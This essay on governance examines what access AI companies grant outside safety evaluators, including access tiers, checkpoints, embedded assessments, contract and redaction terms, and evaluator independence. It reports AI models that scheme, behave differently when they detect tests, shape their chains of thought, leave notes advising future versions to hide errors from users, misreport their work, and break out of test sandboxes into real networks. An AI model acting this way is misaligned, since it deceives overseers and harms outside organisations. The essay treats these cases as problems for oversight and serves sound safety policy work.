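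OpenAI encouraged excitement at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to The Next Web (2026), Brockman's claim took most of the attention, although this was also the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

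Brockman may well have believed what he said, and the public has an interest in knowing what a leading developer thinks it has built. But OpenAI could have sold the same product on the same day with a more modest description. Customers would have lost nothing, and investors and rivals would have had a little less reason to hurry. OpenAI's framework did not require anyone to consider this, and the company has not said that anyone considered it.

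## Levels of access for outside safety researchers

The university researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects a test has asked for full chains of thought and three earlier checkpoints. The company has many options between handing over its model and turning her away, but if it doesn't see them, it will probably turn her away. The table lists these options roughly from least to most revealing. Each row shows what else a researcher can learn, and what else the company risks, compared with the row above.

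| Access | What a researcher can newly find out | What the company newly risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users | Bad publicity |
| Credits and higher limits | How often rare faults occur | Computing costs |
| Versions with fewer refusals | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Misuse by the researcher or by someone who steals her login |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model failed, refused or noticed the test | Rivals training on the text |
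| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training hid but didn't remove | Leaked methods for undoing safeguards |
| Weights and internal activations | What happens inside the model when it misbehaves | Theft of the model |
| Checkpoints and training data | When a fault appeared and what taught it | Leaked training methods |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company's reasoning holds up | Leaked plans and embarrassing facts |
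| Employee-level access | Problems nobody thought to ask about | Exposure of secrets unrelated to the research |

### Sending queries to the model

A researcher with an ordinary account has *black-box access*: she can send the model text and read its answers but cannot see how it produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much. The answers show how the real system behaves, an auditor can easily repeat a query, and the method carries less risk than deeper access. But a researcher who has to wait for the public version cannot influence the launch, and the filters on that version may hide dangerous abilities.

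Limits on use also make rare faults hard to find. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a researcher limited to 100 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while one with 3,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance. Computing costs are straining outside evaluators' budgets, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so free credits help. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but has accepted access and usage credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that depends on such support risks losing it by displeasing the company that provides it. The company also needs to keep the same model running throughout the test. The practical problems for evaluators listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) include updates that invalidate earlier results and providers that switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers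 are busy.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too, for example to protect their test questions. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

To make a version with fewer refusals, the developer leaves out the training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and may also switch off the filters. This version helps a tester find out whether an ordinary model that won't explain how to make a toxin lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. It could also help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

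The raw chain of thought matters most for testing the university researcher's suspicion. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 1 to 2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. A suspicious chain of thought is stronger evidence than a clean one, because a model may learn to control what it writes there, as OpenAI found with Astra. Rivals would need a great deal of this text to train a model on it, so the company can reduce that risk by limiting how much leaves its servers.

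### Looking inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares auditing a model through queries alone to judging software without reading or changing its code. Auditors have to guess which of the many possible inputs matter, and they can miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. They also can't study the model separately from its filters, so they may attribute safe behaviour to the model when a filter produced it.

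Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on data the researcher chooses. If a few hundred examples bring back a dangerous ability, the earlier safety training only hid it. This kind of experiment also shows what customers could do if the company lets them fine-tune the model. The researcher's data would be useful to an attacker, so she has to guard it as carefully as the company guards the model.

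With access to the weights, an outside researcher can calculate *gradients*, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. A program can use the gradients to search for a prompt that makes the model fail, whereas a human tester would have to keep guessing. The researcher can also study *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing text, for patterns such as those associated with lying. Partial access also helps, because if the company reveals the probability of each possible next token, she can calculate the chance of a short dangerous answer, even if it is one in 10,000, without running tens of thousands of queries.

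Google argued to European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about code, since a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that makes access to the weights more valuable. Researchers still need to query the model, because a failure that appears only when someone alters its internals may never occur in normal use. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which has a professional interest in deeper access, though readers can check the technical argument themselves.

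Giving outside researchers full access to a model creates a risk that someone will copy its weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface on the developer's servers, without being able to download the model. In their comparison, this allows every technique for studying the model that full access does. Researchers call this *structured access*, and Charnock and colleagues cite Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager's 2023 work on it. An interface can still leak information, since researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone. The company should therefore limit and record queries for those probabilities too.

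### Looking back through training

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. It said these tests could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made a related argument about theft and internal misuse.

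Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs before the attack. This supports Apollo's point about timing, but it weakens the claim that deeper access is the remedy, since OpenAI's own staff already had full access. Outside researchers would have had no stake in a launch, but someone would still have had to listen to them.

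Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model may miss scheming. A scheming model might do nothing visibly wrong while its developers can watch it, and they might not be able to follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do when they can't. Tests of the finished model would then find nothing, even though an earlier checkpoint might have revealed the scheming before further training hid it. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain how often.

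With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research tested both an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and the released model. The released model schemed half as often as the early one when testers gave it no goal and didn't nudge it, but the rates did not differ significantly when testers pushed the model strongly towards a goal. Someone with access to only the final model would have missed the change, though the comparison can't show whether training removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

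A company can start by giving outside researchers limited access. Apollo suggests that the developer run an outside evaluator's fixed set of tests on its own checkpoints and return the transcripts. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly is better, because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers. For training data, the two sides could begin with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. This work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

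Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a sentence, such as a trick for making training cheaper. A company can protect the data by keeping the analysis on its own machines, but an evaluator who learns a trick will remember it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, and it concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access. Companies therefore have good reason to start with small pilots, but evaluators can't develop the methods without some access. OpenAI accepted part of the argument in November by agreeing to share checkpoints and training data with four outside assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

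### Documents, staff and employee-level access

Some faults lie in what the company did or how it reasoned. For example, engineers might notice alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and respond by training it on more pleasant ones. Each repair may be sensible, but after many of them the model may have learned mainly to write reassuring text. An evaluator could discover this from a log of what the engineers saw and changed. Apollo expects companies to find such a log much easier to share than training data, so a company that refuses to share its data may still be able to share the log.

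Documents also let outsiders test an argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Nobody could have found that gap by querying the model. Interviews can add what documents leave out, such as a disagreement that the final text smoothed over. By giving this access, the company risks embarrassment, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

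In all these arrangements, the researcher has to know what to ask for, and the company chooses what to show her. Employee-level access largely removes that problem. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's four assessors have less access because they cannot read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, as thezvi notes.

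Researchers are then limited by how much they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's assessment inside Anthropic that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the material. He would still rather have the access than not. A small team will probably learn more if it picks two or three questions before it arrives.

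### Proposals for standard levels

Charnock and colleagues want companies and evaluators to describe access in the same terms. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells her about it, and how long she has. They then combine access to the model and information about it into three levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, and may suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
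- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result.

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for without explaining. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses in that time, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, longer tests take up more staff time and may delay a launch, and the model may change before they end.

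A company applying these levels would have to judge how capable a model is before outsiders have tested it. If it underestimated the model, it would give outsiders less access, which would make them less likely to correct the mistake. Setting the level by the top of the forecast range would be safer. A single label can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues count access to raw chains of thought and even checkpoints as black-box access, although both can reveal far more than a customer account.

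Published results should therefore include an exact description of what the evaluator could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard checklist that includes the auditor's identity, methods and access to resources. "We found no deception" means much less from someone who had a customer account for a week than from someone who read the training record. Even a finding based on the training record has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings outside the test.

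### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR tested an arrangement that combined several kinds of access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to assess the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, so it did not tie the work to any product launch. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

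METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies had the right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions after their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

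Each company could also leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any disclosure, and could remove or anonymise unpublished information about itself. METR mentioned removals only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to those conclusions.

The right to leave silently probably made it easier for companies to join a first attempt. It also means readers can't tell whether a company missing from the list of participants joined, disliked its private report and left. If companies leave mainly when the findings are bad, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is. A later round could keep the right to leave but publish the number of companies that started, without naming those that dropped out.

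METR said that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. The need for good relations was also a factor in its later report about Hugging Face.

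### Leaks and tests that reach real systems

Companies usually worry that an outsider will leak something, but a test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Tom's Guide reports that the models had reached the open internet from environments that should have been isolated from it, and METR has been investigating.

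Hacking tests are more informative when safeguards are switched off and the model has tools and repeated attempts, but these conditions also make a mistake in the network setup more damaging. Every outside organisation that runs such tests adds another network that someone could set up wrongly. Before the first run, the company could require its own engineers and the evaluator's to confirm separately that the environment has no route to the internet. It should also name someone who can cut off the model at any hour. For the most capable models, running the test on the developer's own isolated machines avoids relying on a second network, although a developer's environment can fail too, as OpenAI's did in the summer.

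To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on the evaluation can query the model or read its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

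METR lists some easy ways to leak information by mistake. A meeting title may appear on the screen outside a conference room, or an employee may reveal that METR has access to one model by confirming that it doesn't have access to another. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses, but its description of these measures, current to 17 February 2026, includes no entries from the log. A company that wants to know how well the system works should ask to see some before sharing a model.

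Charnock and colleagues suggest several precautions that developers could borrow from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an auditor opens, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not take them away. They also suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, because these precautions all take staff time. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) stress that security has to protect the evaluator as well as the company's data. If the company can see everything an evaluator does on its servers, it may learn of a damaging finding before she has finished checking it.

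### Matching access to the question

Before they negotiate access, the researcher and the company could write down which result would confirm her suspicion and which would count against it. She should then get the least revealing access that would let her tell these results apart. If the company offers less, her report should say which question she could not answer.

A researcher measuring how often an accounting assistant invents entries needs usage credits and a model that doesn't change during the study, but doesn't need the weights. An expert testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs a version with fewer refusals, and probably fine-tuning access, because the public version's failure to help would prove little. An evaluator checking whether a company follows its own safety policy needs access to documents and staff, and needs employee-level access if they doubt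 that the company will select the right documents.

The same rule can help the company divide its limited staff time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous capability threshold, or when the company is using a new kind of safeguard. It makes sense to prioritise these cases, but the company should also reserve some places for researchers who suspect a danger it has not recognised.

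The university researcher needs little beyond what she asked for. Her suspicion gains support if the model's reasoning mentions being tested and its behaviour worsens when she makes the test look like ordinary use. The earlier checkpoints would show whether the pattern appeared during training. She can do all this on the company's servers, without having the weights or training data or working from its office. Launch is six weeks away, which leaves 30 business days. If she gets the 20 that the European code calls for, the company has ten to decide, sign an agreement and set up her account.

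## Choosing the researchers and agreeing the terms

The company has ten business days to give the university researcher access, which is enough only if it already has a draft contract and criteria for choosing outside researchers. Otherwise, lawyers may still be reviewing her request on launch day. Readers of her report will also want to know why the company chose her and what it could stop her from publishing.

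### What to look for in an evaluator

An evaluator's skills should fit the question, such as statistics for measuring how often a model fails, or virology for judging whether it could help a novice grow a virus. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of work by outsiders. For GPT-5, outside laboratories ran their own tests, and subject experts tried biological tasks on a version that never refuses. For gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI asked outsiders only to review its methods, because few organisations beyond the large AI companies could have repeated the experiments. The reviewers' recommendations still changed the final procedure.

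A company can test candidates by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three of four teams discovered the goal, and the team that failed had no access to the weights or training data. A skilled candidate may therefore fail because the company gave them too little access.

Independence is harder to check, because the reward for a favourable report may come later. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment doesn't depend on the results. But an evaluator that relies on such contracts for income will still want the next one. METR declines payment, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It can therefore risk displeasing a company, though it still needs that company's permission to do the work.

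An evaluator who owns shares in the company or a rival has a financial interest in what the report finds. The disclosure form should also cover spouses, as Karnofsky's case shows, and job offers, because AI companies want to hire people with an evaluator's skills. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Another evaluator might soften a report in the hope of such an offer. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A useful rule would bar the company from hiring the evaluator's staff for a year after the report.

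METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. When an evaluator has had a break-in, a company should ask how quickly the evaluator noticed and what it changed. Rejecting every such evaluator would encourage evaluators to keep quiet about break-ins.

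All these criteria favour organisations the company already knows. The university researcher has no record of handling secrets, and she can't build one until somebody trusts her with some. The company could reserve a few places for newcomers and have reviewers score the proposals without seeing who wrote them. It would then run security checks only on the people with the best proposals.

### Invitations, applications and safe harbour

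Deep access usually starts with an invitation from the company. Invitations are quick, and the company can pick people who have kept its secrets before. But it will rarely invite someone who suspects a fault it hasn't thought of, or someone who has embarrassed it.

Open applications at least let researchers with no contacts at a company ask for access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic has run a similar programme for people working on AI safety. Credits would not give the university researcher the checkpoints she needs, though. A company could use the same form for requests for deeper access, provided that it answers by a fixed date and gives reasons for a refusal.

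Terms of service often forbid what a tester needs to do, such as coaxing a model into producing harmful material. A researcher who does this without permission may lose her account or fear a lawsuit. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, then at MIT, and colleagues asked companies for a *safe harbour*, which doesn't require the company to select anyone. The company would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and not to close their accounts. To make the promise about accounts workable, a trusted body such as a university could vouch for researchers, or the company could give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals. Longpre and colleagues thought access programmes were no substitute, partly because the company decides who gets in.

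One objection to safe harbour is that criminals will claim to be researchers. A company can't tell people's motives from their account activity, and it would be reckless to leave a suspected attacker connected during an investigation. Vouching helps, but it leaves out people who don't belong to an institution. The company could suspend their accounts before investigating and promise a human review within a few days. Safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models, so it can't replace invitations or applications. It protects people the company would never have chosen when they test its released products.

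### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies select the researchers but includes some of the protection Longpre wanted. It applies to models powerful enough to pose systemic risks, EU law's term for serious harm on a large scale. Companies that sign it agree that qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate such models. To qualify, the outsiders need expertise in the danger they are assessing, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

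A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. A signatory can also skip it after searching early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finding nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is open to abuse, because a company that demands more security than any nonprofit can afford will find nobody suitable.

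After release, signatories give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish their criteria for judging applications. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by cutting off access, against evaluators who follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. A company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

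These promises are more specific than anything in the White House Accord, but they protect only evaluators the company has accepted, while Longpre's proposal would protect anyone acting in good faith. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these provisions.

### From the September pledges to two agreements

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions included control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

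Two people familiar with the private negotiations said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

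Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to influence the talks. But OpenAI had written in November 2025 that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its reply in October therefore either described a new policy or used "approval" in a narrower sense. One person told Reuters that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

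On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

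Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

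A trial period makes sense for access, since a newcomer may be careless with secrets. It is harder to justify for publication, because a newcomer's finding can be just as important. An evaluator hoping for promotion to the next tier also has a reason not to annoy the company. The university researcher would presumably start in the lowest tier, where Anthropic could block her report. Anthropic could still protect itself if it checked newcomers' reports for confidential information within a fixed time and gave up any say over the rest.

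OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November, gives four organisations separate tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
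| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

The work is worth doing. Apollo's question, for example, follows from an earlier OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

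OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman did not include those qualifications in his September pledge.

### Scope and time

A contract can define the scope as a question or as a list of materials. A question lets the evaluator follow the evidence, but a list is easier for the company to secure. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within the selected run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the work is narrower than METR proposed. METR had asked for a broad survey of misbehaviour and, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

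The two sides can also interpret the agreed scope differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine, including training, tests and internal use of the models. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That could leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models would act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. But OpenAI had described the first stage as covering selected models, so the disagreement may be about how much access Apollo gets at each stage. A contract could prevent much of this by listing the minimum material the evaluator needs to answer each question.

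Evaluators also need a way to request more access when they find something odd. Transluce can ask OpenAI for further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Time limits vary widely. Transluce has six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year, and the two sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027. Apollo has six people for four months, which is roughly 500 days of work if all of them work full time. By comparison, the three people who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face had at most 18 days of work between them.

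OpenAI had planned only two days for that investigation. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A contract should start the investigation period when the company delivers the last of the promised data, so that the company's delays don't reduce the researchers' time.

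### Interviews with staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may interview people OpenAI has approved and may suggest others. It must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

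The company has reasons to limit interviews to a list of approved staff, since interviews take up engineers' time and an employee might reveal an unrelated secret. But a manager might leave out the engineer the evaluator most needs to meet. METR's proposal for private interviews deals with this better. The company could protect its secrets by listing the topics that staff may not discuss, and let the evaluator choose whom to interview.

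Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team ignored an alarm for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the alarm in a log. Without a log or OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but not what the engineer said.

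This attestation rule has some merit, because people misremember and a published rumour could be unfair to the company. Journalists also look for a second source, but they don't need either source to be the organisation under investigation. A fairer version would let the evaluator publish a statement that two employees made separately, alongside the company's denial.

Employees also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly. By mid-October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether that justified dismissing them.

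The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from its promise to evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his final week he watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations investigating the attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a sign of what goes wrong when AI companies supervise themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer.

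Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or lost their jobs for being too helpful. Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. A contract could address this by stating what staff may discuss and promising not to discipline anyone for a truthful answer within those limits. The company would risk little, because the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements too.

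### Ownership, approval and redaction

The contract also has to settle who owns the findings. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let the evaluator use its results for research and academic papers, but only for non-commercial purposes and with OpenAI's written approval before publication. They define confidential information to include the output of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator bound by them could not publish these restrictions.

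The terms in another excerpt are more generous. Researchers can publish results from publicly available versions of a model without approval, and most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. The university researcher would gain little from this, because her most important results would come from checkpoints that are never released to the public. She would need approval to publish those results or have to wait two years.

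An *approval right*, unlike a redaction right, lets the company stop a report altogether. OpenAI's recent contracts have moved from approval towards redaction. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that their devices stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The November agreements let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

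Under the November terms, Transluce controls its own report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule still works like a veto on those results, and outsiders have no other way to learn about the models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, will at least receive the full, unredacted findings. Some delay in publishing would be reasonable, because rivals can learn what is coming from a description of an unreleased model. The contract could let Transluce publish once OpenAI releases the model, or after six months if the model is still unreleased.

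A redaction right can be almost as strong as a veto if the permitted grounds are broad enough. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company. Anthropic's "narrowly defined" redactions sound stricter, but how strict they are depends on the definition.

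Even honest redactions can damage a report, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model misreports its work because its training rewarded it for finishing quickly. The company can remove the exact reward formula, which rivals would like to know, and leave the explanation that rewarding speed caused the fault, which is all readers need. Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. At Anthropic, METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the information. A company should offer both an internal appeal and the right to object publicly, because a committee may side with the company, and a public complaint that can't mention the disputed fact may not persuade anyone.

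Letting researchers describe redactions does the company very little harm. A report can state that the company removed the main evidence for a conclusion without revealing any secrets, and readers then know how far to trust the conclusion. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its pilot. The company should grant them in every contract, including the one with the university researcher, because a redaction that nobody may mention makes the report misleading.

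### Payment and work for rivals

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. This is sensible for an organisation with other income, but a university researcher or a small group may not be able to give up six weeks without pay. If the company does pay a fee, it should be fixed and mostly paid in advance, so that the company can't withhold it after reading a draft. Several companies could also pay into a shared fund that someone else distributes, so that no evaluator depends on a single company's goodwill.

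Companies also worry about evaluators who move between them. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed having company employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI if it applied to whole organisations. Applying it only to individuals is workable but would take more evaluators. Four companies that each wanted a team of six would need 24 people.

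People in the field disagree about whether good evaluators are scarce. Some have argued that companies would gladly host more evaluators if there were more good ones, while METR staff have said that their work is limited more by companies' reluctance to share information than by METR's own capacity. If they are right, exclusivity would do less harm than it seems, because companies use so little of the available expertise. Even so, an evaluator who has seen only one company's practices can't easily tell whether those practices are unusually bad. A ban of, say, three months on working for a rival would protect recent secrets without permanently losing that experience.

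Observers are a worse solution because employees will hesitate to criticise their managers with an observer in the room. The company could keep the conversations private and rely on its file logs to catch leaks.

### Who chooses the examiner

Both companies choose their own examiners. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

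The criticism is right that companies have an incentive to choose lenient evaluators, but METR and Apollo have both been willing to object. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, and Apollo complained about OpenAI's terms while its pilot was still under way. Both organisations are well known enough to survive losing access. A less prominent evaluator could not complain as freely, and the next company may prefer to hire one for that reason.

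Ordinary companies also choose their financial auditors, but in the United States a 2002 law gave that choice to a committee of independent directors at listed companies and set up a public body to inspect the auditors. An AI company could immediately let a committee of independent directors choose its assessors. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could select them from candidates who had passed the security checks, and management would lose only the ability to choose the most lenient one.

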